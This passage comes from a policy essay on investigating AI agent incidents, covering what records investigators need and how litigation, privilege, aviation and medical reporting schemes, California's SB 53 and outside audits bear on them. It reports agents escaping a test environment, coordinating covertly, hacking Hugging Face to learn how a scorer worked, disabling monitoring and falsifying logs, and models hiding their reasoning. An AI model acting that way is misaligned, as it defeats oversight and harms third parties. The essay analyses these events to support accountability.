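Lindmoor's lawyers want Corvane's records so they can assign blame for the deletion. Corvane's engineers, a regulator, or another developer whose agent had started doing the same thing would need many of those records to prevent another deletion.

### What an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. The fault may lie in how the developer built the system, in the agent's surroundings (such as a web page with hidden instructions), or in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). An investigator needs several kinds of record to tell these apart.

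| Item | What it could show about 19 May | What is likeliest to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a recent update had changed the agent's behaviour | Routine updates |
| Full input, including instructions and files the agent had read | Whether something in Lindmoor's files misled the agent | Developers rarely save it |
| Action log | Which commands the agent ran, and in what order | Short retention |
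| Reasoning trace | Why the agent thought the database was a test copy | Short retention and commercial secrecy |
| Monitor output | Whether software had detected this behaviour before | Zero retention, or fear of keeping a list of missed warnings |
| Human decisions | Why the agent didn't ask before deleting | Fear of litigation |

Litigation puts records of human decisions at the greatest risk, and losing them distorts what people learn from an incident. An inquiry with every record except the chat thread would conclude that Corvane's agent mistook a live database for a test copy, and would probably recommend better training. The thread shows that an engineer had already thought of a cheaper fix and that a manager had postponed it.

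An investigator's conclusions also depend on their access to the system. In the example of a financial adviser's corrupted agent, Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare three parties. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. The advisory firm has prompts and tool calls but can't look inside the model. An outside regulator may have only the agent's outputs, so its conclusions will be the least certain. Developers have no standard way to give evidence to outsiders. If the developer has updated the model without announcing it, outsiders may unknowingly test a different version from the one that caused the harm.

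### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from an AI developer's records. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment, coordinated on a message board they improvised, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

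Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relied mainly on the agents' message board and on transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which OpenAI supplied. The message board survived by luck. The agents had posted their messages in a store of cached software files that nobody had designed as a log, and OpenAI copied the store on 20 July.

Because the researchers had both sets, they could check one against the other by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' test environments reset.

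The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have time to reconstruct those, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. The estimates were good enough to put events in order but would be less useful for establishing the minute at which a monitor should have raised an alarm.

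The first selection of records was also much too small. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they got a second, overlapping set of 1,196, found through a simpler search for agents that used the board. Until that visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work. A regulator or plaintiff who gets only one batch of documents could easily make a similar mistake and never have the chance to correct it.

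The reasoning traces changed the explanation of the attack. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states told OpenAI that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key. They cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions. Three weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The actions fit either explanation. The difference matters for prevention because moving the answer key somewhere safer would not have removed most of the agents' reason for the attack.

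Even with these records, the researchers could not be sure of everything they reported. They used AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries played down an obvious deception. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

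### What the inquiry left out

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models that took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR had publicly proposed a broader investigation. According to the news site The Decoder, it wanted independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably work. The agreement excluded both questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

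The report describes in detail how one agent assigned work to hundreds of others, but it contains very little about who at OpenAI decided how closely to watch the tests or what those people knew. California's lawyers want the same information. Fear of lawsuits may not explain why it is missing, because the researchers had six days and METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

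OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers state that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Their private report to the company had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but they could publish only 30. In a footnote, they disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on a developer's goodwill have a reason to be gentle, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a stronger reason to prefer gentle investigators.

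The private report is probably open to discovery. The researchers were not advising OpenAI's lawyers, so privilege is unlikely to cover it, and a plaintiff could demand OpenAI's copy or subpoena METR.

### What California took from OpenAI's publications

OpenAI published a good deal about its failures. It announced the attack on 21 July and later wrote its own report. At the Black Hat security conference, it revealed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

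The California Attorney General used some of this material when suing OpenAI in November. The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face as a sign of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. It also describes the compromise of OpenAI's internal systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also relies on two later publications: OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research, published a month later, finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

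The independent inquiry also seems to have helped the state. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The state's complaint includes the same figures, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

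The state used OpenAI's disclosures against it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A rival that had published nothing about its own agents would have been harder to sue.

However, California mostly objects that OpenAI made too few disclosures. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company admitted to more than 80 losses of control, over four times the number of cases it had published a month earlier, although the two counts may use different definitions. Admitting a failure promptly can't undo the earlier assurances behind the state's deception claims, but it does stop a company from continuing to mislead people.

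Silence wouldn't have hidden the Hugging Face attack either, since the victim had detected it and published its own account. But OpenAI might have kept quiet about the agents that disabled its monitoring, because that happened inside the company. The suit therefore gives developers little reason to hide incidents with an outside victim and more reason to hide those without one. This is unfortunate, because other developers can learn from an internal near miss before anyone gets hurt. It's too early to tell whether developers have started to publish less.

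### How aviation and medicine protect reports

Airlines once had a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but it was also the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes names and other identifying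 details before it adds a report to a public database.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. This is good evidence that the promise persuades people to report, but it doesn't show how many crashes the reports have prevented. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of companies and government agencies, says its work helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from confidential reporting.

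Many airlines run their own reporting schemes, in which representatives of the company, the employees' union and the FAA review reports together. Plaintiffs have sometimes obtained these reports. In 1997, after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida gave the airline's reports a limited privilege. But in 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognise such a privilege for Comair, after one of its planes took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, killing 49 people. Congress had restricted what the FAA could release to the public but had not created a privilege against discovery.

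Airlines have kept these schemes despite the Kentucky ruling. American Airlines' scheme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because of a dispute between the company and the pilots' union over discipline, but they later revived it. An engineer at an AI developer may similarly worry more about annoying a manager than about being quoted in court.

The United States treats accident investigations differently. By statute, no one may use any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident in a suit for damages. Under the board's regulations and court decisions, this ban covers the board's conclusions about the cause but not its investigators' factual reports. The investigators can testify about what they found but can't give opinions. Manufacturers and airlines can take part in the investigation, but victims' lawyers can't. A victim's family can therefore use the flight data but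 has to pay its own experts to explain it.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to an approved patient safety organisation, and the material is then generally privileged in federal and state courts. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or information that the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that it also didn't cover incident reports that state law required, even though the hospital had put them in its protected system.

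Some evidence suggests that the Act has helped. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2019 that over half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent further errors. These are the hospitals' own opinions, not measured reductions in harm. The national database meant to combine their reports published its first figures only that year. Schwartz found that hospitals became more open while lawsuits continued, which suggests that privilege was not the only cause.

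### What would carry over to AI

The part of NASA's scheme that would be easiest to transfer is that reports go to a body that can't punish the person reporting. Corvane's engineers could have told such a body in April that their agent had wiped an internal database while tidying up. If the body had passed on an anonymous warning, other developers could have tested their own agents, and Lindmoor might have restricted what the agent could delete.

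The developers of the most powerful models would find it much harder to stay anonymous, because there are so few of them. Readers would have recognised an account of the Hugging Face attack even if it had left out OpenAI's name. Anonymity would work better for the many thousands of businesses that use AI agents, and for individual engineers, who could describe a common failure without naming their employer.

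AI incident investigations would also benefit from separating facts from conclusions, as American accident investigations do. Lindmoor could then use Corvane's logs and alerts in court, but not an independent board's opinion about the cause. However, this works in aviation because investigators have good records. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and Kierans and colleagues note that aviation standards require companies to document safety-critical software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it. An AI investigation board would often find that nobody had saved the full input or the model version.

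The board would also need the power to demand records and decide what to investigate. The transportation safety board can do both, while Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's agreement for each. With these powers, a board could ask who had decided how to monitor the agents without worrying that the company would refuse to work with it again.

The main danger of a privilege for safety reviews is that a developer could use a protected report to hide what it knew earlier. The Patient Safety Act deals with this fairly well by leaving the original records outside the privilege. If AI law copied it, Corvane could send its June report to a safety organisation in confidence, but Lindmoor could still get the April alert and the chat thread. The engineers could analyse the deletion more freely afterwards, but the privilege wouldn't make it any easier for them to argue about the danger beforehand.

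Kierans and colleagues also describe a different way to reduce the conflict, taken from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident in the United States at roughly the insurance available to the industry, so that victims can be paid quickly. If an AI scheme paid victims without making them prove fault, their lawyers would have less need for a damaging email as evidence. But if a cap means that a developer pays for only part of the damage, the developer has less reason to prevent an accident.

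### Confidential reports in California

In the survey by Casper and colleagues, only the EU had enacted a duty to report AI incidents. California has since created one through SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

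The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified logs might qualify, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their honesty, but a developer's lawyer could reasonably argue either way. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting rules and require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Such a rule would also remove some of the legal advantage that competitors gain by not looking for incidents.

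SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or a rival can't get a copy through a records request. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying details. The office can also share reports with other government bodies. This protection is weaker than NASA's, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and could use a report to decide whom to investigate.

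These reports probably remain open to discovery. California's public-records law doesn't limit what litigants can demand from one another, and SB 53 creates no separate privilege. The state might resist producing its own copy by arguing that it received the report in confidence, but a plaintiff could ask the developer for its copy and the underlying logs. Comair was in the same position. A developer therefore has good reason to report only what the statute requires, in cautious language.

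### What outside auditors may see

In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors start. Until those standards appear, an auditor's access will probably depend on its contract, which could let the auditor read closed alerts and interview the people who closed them, or could limit the auditor to policies and summaries.

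A voluntary accord can't create a privilege, so a developer that shows an auditor its lawyers' advice runs the usual risk of waiving privilege over it. The auditor's own notes could also be disclosed. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to protect an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities, even though the firm argued that companies would become less frank with their auditors. The Court reasoned that an auditor has a public responsibility that a company's lawyer doesn't have.

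Financial auditors still keep working papers, partly because professional rules require it. AI auditors have no comparable tradition. Without a rule about what they must record, they could report their worst findings by phone, as many breach investigators do. The standards due in January would help if they required auditors to record what they examined, what the developer withheld and which problems they found.

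### When the reasoning isn't written down

Some of what investigators need may soon be impossible to record in readable form. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning as a way to monitor the models.

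Neither lawsuits nor retention policies caused this. A law could require Corvane to keep every reasoning trace for ten years, and investigators of a later deletion might still find no reasoning between the customer's request and the command. They would know what the agent did but have much less evidence of why. In the Hugging Face case, a gap like this could have left investigators with the theory that the agents were trying to get an answer key.

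Preserving the exact model and its full input would then matter more, because investigators could run the model again, change one detail at a time, and study its internal activity. OpenAI kept the main model from the July attack but had encrypted and deactivated it by the time the outside researchers arrived. They couldn't run it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.
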